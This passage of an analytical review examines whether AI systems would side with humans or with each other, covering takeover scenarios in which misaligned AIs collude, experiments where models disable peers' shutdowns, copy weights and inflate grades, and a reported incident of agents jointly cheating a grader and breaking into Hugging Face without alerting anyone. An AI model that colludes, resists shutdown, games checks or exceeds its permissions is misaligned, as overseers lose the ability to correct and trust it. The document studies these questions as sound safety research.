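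The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed more than once. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the forecast for AI that can program on its own moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, with superintelligence set at 2034. A few months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his own median date for full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. In the scenario, four months pass between an AI that outdoes every human AI researcher and full superintelligence. If the same slowdown applied to that stage, it would take four and a half to six months, which is still very little time to find an ally.

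AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 scenario, changes the story in a way that bears more directly on whether humans would have an AI ally. It gives the leading company two competitors only a month behind and lets the misaligned American AI, Agent-4, resist being shut down. Kokotajlo admitted that Agent-4 unrealistically "just rolls over and dies" in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*.

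In the new scenario, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and contacts China's AI, which is also misaligned. The two combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation, in which neither can seize power without the other. But one American competitor has aligned its model, Elara-3. By December 2027 the misaligned pair have weapons and influence in many countries, though they estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10 per cent. They offer Elara-3 Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, for the benefit of the United States and its allies, and would keep the other three quarters themselves. Elara-3 wants to avoid a war that would kill people, so it accepts and tells the White House. The three AIs then design a new Consensus-1 to enforce the deal.

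AIs collude in both scenarios, but in the second an AI does take the human side and saves humanity, though humanity loses a great deal. The governments that sheltered the misaligned AIs do worse because their AIs betray them, and the Chinese government eventually falls. Neither story is evidence of what real AIs would do. The second depends on one company solving alignment, and its author is more optimistic about that than the rest of the project's team. He also tried two endings without a deal between the AIs, found problems with both, and was unsure whether those problems reflected reality or his own lack of imagination.

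### Davidson and Finnveden on who would collude with whom

The clearest argument over this step took place on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's response to *AI 2027*. Lukas Finnveden wrote that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably join forces to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. GideonF was less sure, because one of three AIs might use human resources to defeat the other two in return for 80 per cent of everything, when colluding would bring it only a third. On those figures, an AI certain of its third would expect to gain by siding with the humans if it saw more than a 42 per cent chance that they would win together and the humans would hand over the promised share.

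Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought any such deal would be fake, because humans could not enforce it or check that the AI meant it. Ruthenis thought the AI would betray humans once they were no longer useful, and that if they asked for tools to verify its promises, it would supply tools with hidden flaws.

Tom Davidson then asked why AIs would collude with each other "rather than with some human group". A single faction that defected to the humans could expose all the others, and humans could make their offers openly. Finnveden supported making such offers but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected the AIs to find some way to communicate. He also doubted that humans would credibly offer a large share of future resources, or that they could tell which faction was honest once the AIs were far more capable than humans.

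Davidson replied that being able to communicate only made AIs equal to humans as negotiators. He thought humans had an advantage in making promises, because they could use courts they were committed to upholding. AIs plotting a takeover would be planning to lie and break the law, so they would have little reason to trust each other. Revolutionaries often turn on one another for the same reason. Finnveden expected the AIs to rely less on promises than on making sure each of them kept some bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson accepted that AIs might be more willing than humans to make such arrangements.

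They also disagreed about how much humans would have to offer. Davidson pointed out that a few people could fund an offer without the consent of all humanity, and that a small share might be enough for an AI that values each extra unit of resources less than the last. Suppose an AI has an even chance of winning a third of everything by colluding. If it values every unit equally, it will give up the plot only for a guaranteed share of at least 16.7 per cent. If the value it places on resources grows only with the square root of the amount, 8.3 per cent is enough. Finnveden agreed, but he was mainly worried about AIs that wanted as much as they could get.

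Davidson thought the evidence of which side was honest might be simple, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself off the company's servers. Finnveden replied that AIs might know things people couldn't check, and might make arguments too tangled for people to find the flaw. Davidson conceded that a careful AI might choose only plots that were hard to explain to humans, though this would limit its options.

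Finnveden ended up doubting people as much as AIs. He put the chance that humans would make a large offer below 50 per cent, even if the offer would prevent a takeover. This estimate is a good reason not to count on a deal, but it does not show that no AI would accept one.

### Whether the AIs would all be misaligned

The pessimists are right that similar training reduces the chance of finding at least one loyal AI among many, because it makes different companies more likely to fail together. Suppose that five companies each have a 30 per cent chance of aligning their AI. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If all five use the same method and succeed or fail together, the probability is 30 per cent.

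But in that 30 per cent of cases, all five AIs are loyal. Shared methods can spread a success as easily as a mistake. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, the company that makes Elara-3 succeeds partly by using a competitor's research. So similar training alone is no reason to expect disloyalty. The pessimists also need to show that the common method is more likely to fail than to work, and that depends on the unsolved problem of alignment.

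### Whether AIs would gain more from each other

Yudkowsky has argued that two AIs that each want the whole universe still have a reason to cooperate, unless their goals are exact opposites. If each values getting the universe at 1 and any other outcome at 0, a war that destroys both is worth 0 to each. Both would prefer to remove the humans and toss a coin for the universe, which is worth 0.5 to each.

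The same reasoning allows an AI to cooperate with humans against the other AI. Avoiding a destructive war benefits an AI whichever partner it has, so that benefit alone does not determine which partner it would choose. The choice depends on how much humans demand and, as in Caplow's theory of coalitions, on whether they are strong enough to affect the result.

An AI might also hesitate to help strip the weakest party of its property, because doing so would set a precedent. Newer models overtake older ones within months, so that AI might soon be the weakest itself. Yudkowsky and Soares's farmer does not worry about being treated like a hen, since he does not expect to become one. The precedent would matter less to an AI that could keep improving itself or write its own interests into its successor.

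### Whether AIs could verify each other's promises

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. An AI does not automatically understand another network better than people do. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses the ideal case for the pessimists, in which AIs read each other's code and adopt one shared set of goals. It cautions that an AI's values may not be written down as a formula others can read, and that the AI may be running different code from what it shows them.

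*AI 2027* has the same difficulty. Agent-4 thinks in an internal language that is as foreign to the previous model as that model's thoughts are to humans. At first, Agent-4 knows little more than people do about how goals work inside an AI. It solves the problem by running 300,000 copies of itself at about 60 times human speed, and can then rewrite much of itself as readable code. So the scenario needs a major scientific advance before AIs can inspect each other reliably.

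People could use that advance to check whether their own AI was loyal. In the scenario, Agent-4 deliberately gives confusing accounts of its research to prevent this. Whether AIs can trust each other in a way that excludes humans may therefore depend on whether humans or AIs learn to read neural networks first. Ruthenis's warning about flawed tools applies if people get the method from the AI they want to inspect, but much less if they develop it earlier with weaker systems.

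Building a joint successor is no easier, because both AIs have to solve alignment well enough to trust the result. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, the AIs remain unsure whether their joint successor, Consensus-1, will keep the bargain, and they need nearly a year to make enough of the chips it runs on. Until then, the deal depends on shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast cables between many of the remaining chips. Human inspectors could check compliance with these measures as well as an AI could.

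*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* says that AIs could plausibly inspect each other's code, but that they wouldn't need to in order to side against humans. Inspection may be unnecessary if the AIs understand their common situation much better than people do. But if they couldn't verify each other's promises, they would face the same commitment problem as states.

### Drexler on preventing collusion

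Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could use highly capable AI without trusting any single system. K. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed dividing large tasks among many specialised systems. Some would compete to suggest plans, others would look for faults in them, humans would choose, and further systems would carry out the work in small steps or monitor it. He returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which lists the conditions that help or hinder collusion:

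| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| few systems need to take part | many systems need to take part |
| it works even when some refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | they have different histories and opposing goals |
| any system can contact any other | information flows only through a few fixed channels |
| they meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | each makes a single decision and sees little |
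| they all know that these conditions hold | they lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler pointed out that the conditions on the right are often good engineering anyway. A company that wants reliable answers will ask several different systems and have others criticise the results. Any one critic could then expose a deception.

In an online discussion with Drexler, Yudkowsky argued that it was arrogant to expect twenty much smarter entities to betray each other when they would all do better by cooperating. He said they would think of something the designer had not. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach required something close to a theorem. Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to stop stronger AIs six months later. Drexler proposed using them to design and build physical defences first, so that whatever a later AI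 planned would have limited effect.

Drexler makes a strong case against the claim that AIs would inevitably collude, at least where people choose the systems and control how they communicate. Companies may not meet those conditions. Many use copies of one model both to do the work and to check it, because that is cheap, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that models can already pass secret messages to models trained separately. Drexler's method also offers little protection against AI factions already running on stolen servers, where nobody would limit their communications, so it would have to be in place before the war, like Buterin's air filters.

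### How much depends on the capability gap

The case against any AI ally is most convincing when AIs are vastly more capable than people. Humans would then have almost nothing to trade, could not follow an AI informer's evidence, and would be no use in a fight. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. They say this arrangement could not last, though they do not claim to know when the humans there would take over.

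If the gap is small, each of these obstacles shrinks. People can still check many claims for themselves, and AIs still need human power stations and repair crews. The AIs may also be no better than people at reading each other's minds. An alliance then looks possible, though it may not hold as the AIs improve.

Rapid progress would shorten this period and could remove the rivals that humans hoped to play against each other. Planned Obsolescence warns that one company could pull so far ahead that people might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. Only one AI would matter in that case, so there would be no collusion between factions.

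Some pessimists conclude that people should slow AI development instead of looking for an AI ally. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen called in July for a deal among the major powers that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. Such a deal would also leave more time for the work proposed under the other two positions, aligning a defender and making promises that an AI would have reason to believe.

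### Where the three positions part

The three positions disagree first about whom AI systems side with when their own interests, their instructions and the interests of other AIs conflict. Researchers have begun to test this with experiments on peer-preservation, in which a model breaks its instructions to keep another model running.

They also disagree about whether humans could control an AI strong enough to defeat a rogue AI. Pessimists expect any AI strong enough to win the war to be too strong for people to control. The hope for aligned defenders depends on the same system being both strong enough and under human control. Bargaining with an AI faction doesn't require control, but humans would need to keep enough leverage to hold the faction to its promises.

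## Whether AI systems side with humans or with each other

If AI systems would rather cooperate with each other than with people, as the pessimists expect, signs of this might already appear in models far too weak to take over. Researchers have looked for them mainly in experiments on peer-preservation. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents also joined an attack that no human had ordered, and they left a record of their reasons.

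### The peer-preservation study

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from six American and Chinese companies. Each model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where doing its job properly would lead to the shutdown of a second AI agent, its peer. Nobody told the model to protect the peer. The team used six scenarios to look for four kinds of behaviour. The supplement to a follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes them.

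| Behaviour | The model's task | How it could protect the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Grade the peer's finances, or score 20 of its answers | Give it a pass it had not earned |
| Disabling the shutdown | Score the answers, with access to the file that controls shutdowns | Switch the setting off |
| Feigned compliance | Score the answers and shut the peer down if it fails, with or without monitoring | Follow the rules only when monitored |
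| Copying weights | Move or delete files on a server that holds the peer's weights | Save the weights on another server |

The model learned about its peer from a memory file, which summarised 47 rounds of games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, that the two had supposedly played. A good peer had cooperated almost every time and had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. A neutral peer scored 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. The researchers chose games unrelated to the office task so that the model would have less reason to keep the peer because it was useful.

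All eight models protected peers in some runs. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a good peer's shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, arguing that the shutdown was unethical and that the peer deserved an appeal. Models also protected bad peers, but much less than good ones. A peer's presence also affected how some models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own in 31 per cent of trials with a peer and 1 per cent without one. Kahn (2026) reports several of these results in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*.

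A defender that behaved like this would be a poor ally against a rogue AI, because its main job would be to shut down other AIs. The most worrying result is that models protected bad peers, since a rogue AI would be a bad peer. Haiku's open refusals would do less harm than secret sabotage, because people would know they needed another tool.

The rate of copying weights is harder to interpret, however, because Potter's team did not measure a baseline for it, and a careful assistant might save any large file before someone wipes a server. For misreporting, the team subtracted the rate at which the model inflated grades when no shutdown depended on them, and for feigned compliance it compared runs with and without monitoring. The follow-up adds a control for copying by replacing the weights with a customer database that company policy describes as no longer needed.

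Caution cannot explain every case. In one recorded run of the follow-up, a notice allowed the model to transfer only files from 2025 or later. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the date on its peer's 2024 file so that it qualified, and gave the peer's high trust score as the reason.

The set-up may also have encouraged the behaviour. The model read about a relationship that had no bearing on its task, and might have concluded that the relationship was supposed to matter. Under its standard instructions, it did not need permission to complete the task. According to Kahn, researchers at Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer study, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team's follow-up includes runs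 without the standard instructions, and others in which the memory file describes conversations about the weather and astronomy instead of games.

Song said her team does not know why the models protect each other. The models might be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, overextending a rule against causing harm, or genuinely trying to preserve their peers. The reason matters because a model that overextends a rule against harm should protect people as well, while a model that is loyal to other AIs might not.

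### Human colleagues in the same position

A separate team repeated part of the study later in 2026 with five of the eight models. The models again protected their peers, and in most scenarios they did so more often when the peer had a better record. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team had also got results that differed from its published ones when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model between runs, so the 99.7 per cent figure may no longer hold for the current version.

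The replication team then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who had the same record of trust and would lose their job if the model gave them a low score. Across the four models in this test, the team found no significant difference between the protection given to the human and to the AI. The models had noticed the change, since an AI judge that read their reports could tell they were writing about a person in at least 99.8 per cent of runs.

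The sample size is unclear. The paper's text gives 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and record, but a table in the appendix lists 50 for the original study and 100 for the replication. The table's columns may be swapped, so 50 is the safer figure. With 50 runs in each version and rates near 50 per cent, a gap between human and AI would have to reach about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant, or about 14 with 100 runs. A moderate preference for AIs could therefore have gone undetected in any one comparison, though a strong one would probably have shown up.

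If the models were loyal to AI systems as a group, they should have protected an AI more than a human with the same record. They protected both about equally, which fits a general reluctance to harm a trusted partner much better. This is encouraging for an alliance, because people could earn this protection too. But a misaligned AI could also earn it by cooperating with its supervisor for a few weeks, which is less encouraging for supervision.

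It is also unclear whether models will protect their peers more as they improve, and the results so far show no simple trend. In the Chinese model family Qwen3.5, larger versions tended to protect peers less than smaller ones, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning time increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

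There is also evidence from real events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

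In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets were impossible to break into in the permitted way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on 8 July one of them found a place where it could leave messages for others, and it asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

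Many of these agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to cheat. They believed that an automated grader would read the record of their actions, and they wanted to know how to deceive it, though OpenAI was not using such a grader. Some agents thought that Hugging Face might hold useful information, and on 11 July hundreds of agents dropped other projects to break into its systems. In total, about 700 took part. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack quickly joined. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining attackers on 13 July.

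Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One noted this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided the activity was malicious and took no part. Another limited its part because it did not want to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using stolen credentials. The investigators do not say how many agents refused. Over 90 per cent of the 533 joined, so at most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

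No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. The agents could restrain each other. When one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private data set, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied.

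This silence gives some reason to doubt that a plot involving many AIs would be exposed, even though one informer would be enough. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting a human, there would have been about a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one doing so. Either the chance was far smaller than 1 per cent, or the agents' decisions were not independent. Copies of the same model in the same situation are likely to reason alike, so 700 copies may offer little more hope of an informer than one. However, nobody had given the agents an obvious place to report to or promised them anything for reporting, both of which Redwood's proposals for deals with AIs recommend.

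### Why the agents helped each other

The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, and 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour. Most agents were therefore mainly trying to pass the test, although many also shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores.

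Some agents took risks for the others by running experiments that could have wrecked their own tasks, and several crashed as a result. But the organisers often recruited agents that were about to run out of time, or that thought they had already spoiled their chances. One volunteer reasoned that its own stake was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first suggested one of these experiments prepared to run it, then cancelled because it judged the risk to its score too high. This behaviour is closer to helping each other cheat in an exam than to sacrificing oneself for a cause.

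Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis because there was far too much material for people to read. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them. They also suspect it described the agents too charitably. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the classification of motives, which the investigators had little time to check.

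The incident is still weak evidence about how rival AI factions would behave. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a single research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also made. They were all taking the same test, and no agent lost anything when another succeeded. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain much of what happened. Most of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier were also present: the agents had similar histories and goals, could all contact each other, and met repeatedly. Two AI factions competing for the same chips would have much less in common.

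The incident does show how quickly one faction can form. Within four days, agents that had started with no contact had coordinators, rules for vetoing each other's plans, and digital signatures to stop impersonation. An aligned defender that ran as many copies could benefit from the same ability to organize quickly. But a company that used copies of one model to watch other copies would be taking a serious risk.

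Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest that the agents may have thought of the whole group as a single self. If so, an agent that gave up its own score was not being generous to others. Copies of one model might then stay loyal to each other but treat every other AI as a stranger.

### How models from different developers treat each other

Cassel and colleagues, working at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, measured "welfare regard", which they define as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for the others' own sake. They placed five models from five companies in seven workplace settings and observed how each model treated another AI. In one setting, a manager saw a reviewer insult an AI that the manager supervised. In another, an agent could give up its turn on a shared computer so that a second agent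 could finish its work.

Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard on average and GPT-5.5 the least, but the ranking varied by setting. Grok 4.3 almost never comforted an insulted subordinate, yet it was the most willing to give up computing time. Kindness to other AIs also depended heavily on the model's role. Claude, Gemini and GPT together offered support in 43 per cent of cases when they managed the other AI and in 14 per cent when it was a peer.

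Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than other models, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Averaged over the settings, a model's rates for its own family and for other families differed by up to 13 percentage points. Cassel and colleagues do not know why. Models may treat a shared family name as a sign of group membership, or a model may have better grounds to trust a partner that reasons as it does.

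Favouritism of this kind fits the bargaining view somewhat better than the pessimists' view. If AIs sided with their own families, humans might be able to choose between several factions instead of facing one bloc of all AIs. But the test was very different from a war, since a model gives up almost nothing by comforting a colleague. Cassel and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that welfare regard leads current models to collude. Every recipient was an AI, so the results cannot show whether a model would favour an AI over a person.

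The contest over computing time came closest to a conflict between factions. When an agent would not give up its place, the other sometimes tried to deceive it. A copy of Gemini sent Kimi, a Chinese model, a fake system message saying the exercise was over and telling it to cancel its jobs. The models usually recognized these tricks, and one replied, "Nice try". At least in this small dispute, being AIs did not guarantee that models from different companies would treat each other in good faith.

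Differences between models can also prevent collusion. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered competing agents a secret tool that let two of them work together against the rest. They told the agents that the tool was unfair, and it worked only if both partners accepted it. One model's refusals blocked most of the alliances the others wanted. Whether a group of AIs can collude may therefore depend on its most reluctant member, as Drexler argued. This protection works only if the plot needs that member, and two AI factions could leave it out.

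### Whether models report each other

Humans who rely on AI supervisors, or who hope to buy information from a defector, need an AI that will tell them what another AI has done. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents judged each other's work under rules that required them to see the partner's complete log first. Pairs that had learned to collude accepted the work without the log in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for fresh agents. When an auditor then asked each agent whether its partner had sent the log, none covered for the partner.

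The colluders broke a rule together but did not lie about it afterwards, even though telling the truth also exposed their own conduct. That is a good reason to question AIs directly and separately. An AI with long-term plans might be less honest, because it would understand what the auditor meant to do with the answer. These agents also had little to lose, since their offence was a missing log, not an attempt to take over a company.

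Volunteering a report is harder than answering a question, because the AI has to decide that the matter is serious and find someone to tell. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent a way to report another for breaking the rules at any point. Agents are told that reporting is every agent's responsibility, and a report may lead to a ban. A separate AI judge compares the accused agent's recent actions with the rules. Without such a check, an agent could use false accusations to get rid of a competitor.

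There is better evidence that models will report people. In *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave ten models access to the files of 330 fictional workplaces. Some contained signs of fraud or dangerous products, and others only signs of private matters such as a job search. Six of the models reported the user to someone else without being explicitly told to. Several, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this in about 3 to 30 per cent of cases. Gemini sometimes reported the employer instead, and in several cases it emailed outside regulators to say that the company was monitoring its staff.

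These figures can't be fairly compared with the 700 attackers, none of which reported anything, so they don't show that AIs inform on people but not on each other. The models in the workplace test had a list of contacts and a way to send messages, and they had done nothing wrong themselves. OpenAI's agents saw no obvious person to contact, and most were taking part in the offence. A fair test would give the same model the same evidence and contacts, and change only whether the wrongdoer was a human or an AI.

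### A more direct experiment

Potter's team has come closest to making a model choose between a human and another AI. In one part of *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the model has to clear a server that holds the weights of its AI peer and the files of a human partner called Sarah Chen. A second server has room for either the weights or the files, but not both. The model has played 47 rounds of games with each partner, and both have a trust score of 9.5. In some early runs, models avoided the choice by moving other files to make room for both, so the researchers added a version with different files.

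This tests loyalty better than two separate experiments would, one with a human and one with an AI. But the two losses are unequal. Deleting the weights might end the peer, whereas Chen would lose a research data set or her visa and tax documents. A model that saved the peer might only be avoiding what it saw as the greater loss. In the researchers' example, the peer also belongs to the model's own family. A different experiment varies the peer's family, for instance by pairing Gemini with an agent called Claude, but no human competes for the model's help there. None of these partners has a goal that conflicts with the model's own.

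A direct test would give models from different developers opposed goals and let them choose between a human and an AI partner. Researchers could adapt the board game that Vinacke and Arkoff used in 1957 to study coalitions. One AI would have a strength of 4, an AI from another company a strength of 3, and a human a strength of 2. Any two players could join forces, beat the third and divide a prize. Caplow's theory predicts that one of the AIs would team up with the human, but not which one. If the pessimists are right, the two AIs would be more likely to join forces and leave the human with nothing.

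The researchers would need to separate a preference for AIs from ordinary bargaining. They could repeat each game with the same offers but swap the labels, so that the model took the human for an AI and the AI for a human. They could also raise the human's offer step by step. If the model changed sides at the same offer under either label, it would have shown no special loyalty to AIs. They would need about 200 games to reliably detect that a model chose the AI partner 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, which is probably four times as many as the replication team ran for each condition.

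The same game could test the disagreement between Davidson and Finnveden. In some rounds the experimenters would enforce any promise the human made, as a court might, but not the promises the AIs made to each other. In other rounds nobody would enforce anything, and the two AIs could talk in private. Davidson's argument implies that the human would win more partners when promises were enforceable. Finnveden's implies that talking in private would often let the AIs reach their own arrangement.

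Current models might treat the experiment as a game and pursue their assigned goals without caring who won. Researchers could reduce that problem by training the models to have opposed goals, instead of only describing the goals in a prompt, and by letting them compete for something they use, such as computing time. They could also repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If more capable models more often chose each other over a human offering the same terms, the pessimists would have evidence for what is now the most speculative part of their argument.

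## Whether an AI can be both under control and strong enough to win

An ally has its own interests and may act on them, as France and Pakistan did. People who could not find an AI they trusted might prefer to use a program as a weapon, giving it the single task of destroying the rogue AI and switching the program off afterwards. But a program able to beat a rogue AI would need many of the abilities that made the rogue dangerous.

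In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, considered two programs of this kind, along with an electromagnetic pulse and a shutdown of the internet. He chose measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumed that the rogue AI had spread worldwide, or soon would, and that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

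### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

The first program, "digital vermin", would deprive a rogue AI of computing power by copying itself onto the machines the AI was using and keeping their processors busy with useless calculations. Vermeer credits the concept to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms that escaped from a simulation and went feral.

Vermin would have to break into unfamiliar systems and stay there. They would also have to change themselves quickly enough to settle in new environments and survive the rogue's countermeasures. Ideally they would have an off switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional. People might care more about stopping the rogue than about cleaning up afterwards, and the rogue might find the switch and use it.

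The second program, a hunter/killer AI, would find copies of the rogue and delete them. It too would have to break into systems and stay there. It would need the skill to contain or erase an adversary that adapts and has considerable computing power, and it would have to remain under human control or be aligned with humans. Vermin might be easier to build because they could work without recognising the rogue, but they would slow down hospitals' and power companies' computers. A hunter could spare those computers if it could reliably tell the rogue's files from everything else.

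Vermeer thinks defenders could probably obtain the necessary hacking skill, because the rogue AI would presumably have it already. That is reasonable if the defenders still have access to the strongest models and the rogue AI has not secured the machines it holds against other intruders.

Someone tried a simple version of the hunter in August 2003, after a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) called Blaster infected Windows machines around the world. Within days, an unknown programmer released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. It was also programmed to remove itself the following year. But Welchia produced so much traffic as it searched for machines that it disrupted several large networks, including the US Navy's. Welchia did this damage while following its instructions, and a hunter/killer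 AI that could change its own methods might also stop following its instructions.

### Vermeer's dilemma

Vermeer doubts that a hunter/killer AI could be both strong enough to win and safely under control. To compete with a rogue AI, it might need the same freedom to choose targets, change its methods and act without waiting for approval, but that freedom would make it harder to correct or stop. Another AI could supervise it, but the supervisor's restrictions might hold it back so much that it lost.

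A moderate restriction could change the outcome. Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies, their number grows by 50 per cent a day if nobody interferes, and an unrestricted hunter then deletes half of them each day. The number of copies is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 each day, so about 56 remain after ten days. If the hunter has to ask each machine's owner for permission, it may delete only a quarter of the copies a day. The number is then multiplied by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 each day, so the rogue has about 3,250 copies after ten days.

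By the same numbers, an off switch would be hard to use. If people stopped the hunter when ten copies of the rogue were left, the rogue would be back to 1,000 in less than twelve days. They would have to let the hunter run long after the danger seemed to be over, because they could not be sure it had found the last copy.

Vermeer's main reason for hope is that the rogue might have to steal its computing power from scattered devices, while the hunter could openly use whole data centres. This advantage, which aligned defenders would also have, might make up for the restrictions on the hunter. In the example, a second group of restricted hunters that deleted a quarter of the copies the first group missed would bring the daily factor down to 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.84, and the number of rogue copies would fall again.

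This works only if more computing power makes the hunter more effective, as Vermeer notes. If the delay comes from owners who are slow to give permission, extra hunters will wait for the same replies. Also, not every dangerous AI has to steal its computing power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning. OpenAI supplied all that computing power without knowing about the attack. The hunter's advantage would therefore be greater against an AI that had fled to stolen machines than against one still running inside a large developer.

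### A pulse or an internet shutdown

Vermeer nevertheless considers AI tools more likely to work than his other two options. One of these is an electromagnetic pulse over a wide area, which a government would create by exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The walls of a data centre might protect much of the equipment inside. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike, and the defenders would lose electricity and computers they needed themselves.

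Many companies and governments would have to cooperate to shut down the internet worldwide, because the network has so many alternative routes. The shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services and power grids. A capable AI might still find ways to communicate, and even a successful shutdown would only contain it. People would then have to remove the AI from infected machines without using the internet to coordinate.

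Vermeer suggests combining the options. Governments might send in the hunter first, then restrict the internet to keep surviving copies from spreading, and use a pulse only if everything else had failed. The order matters because the later measures would also harm the hunter. Restricting the internet could cut it off from the machines it had not yet searched and from the data centres that gave it its advantage, and a pulse might destroy those data centres.

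Vermeer calls the AI tools highly speculative, and being a better option than 150 nuclear explosions is not strong evidence that they would work. He concludes that governments should plan a joint response before any crisis, which could make more local and less destructive measures possible. He considers preventing such a crisis even more important.

### Hugging Face's defence in July 2026

Hugging Face used AI much more cautiously when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security system used a language model to pick out serious alerts from the daily noise, and connections between several of them revealed the intrusion. The company's own AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to work out their order, identify the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from false trails. They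 finished in hours, while the job would usually have taken days.

Staff first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models that run on their developers' servers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The records were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had tried Anthropic's.

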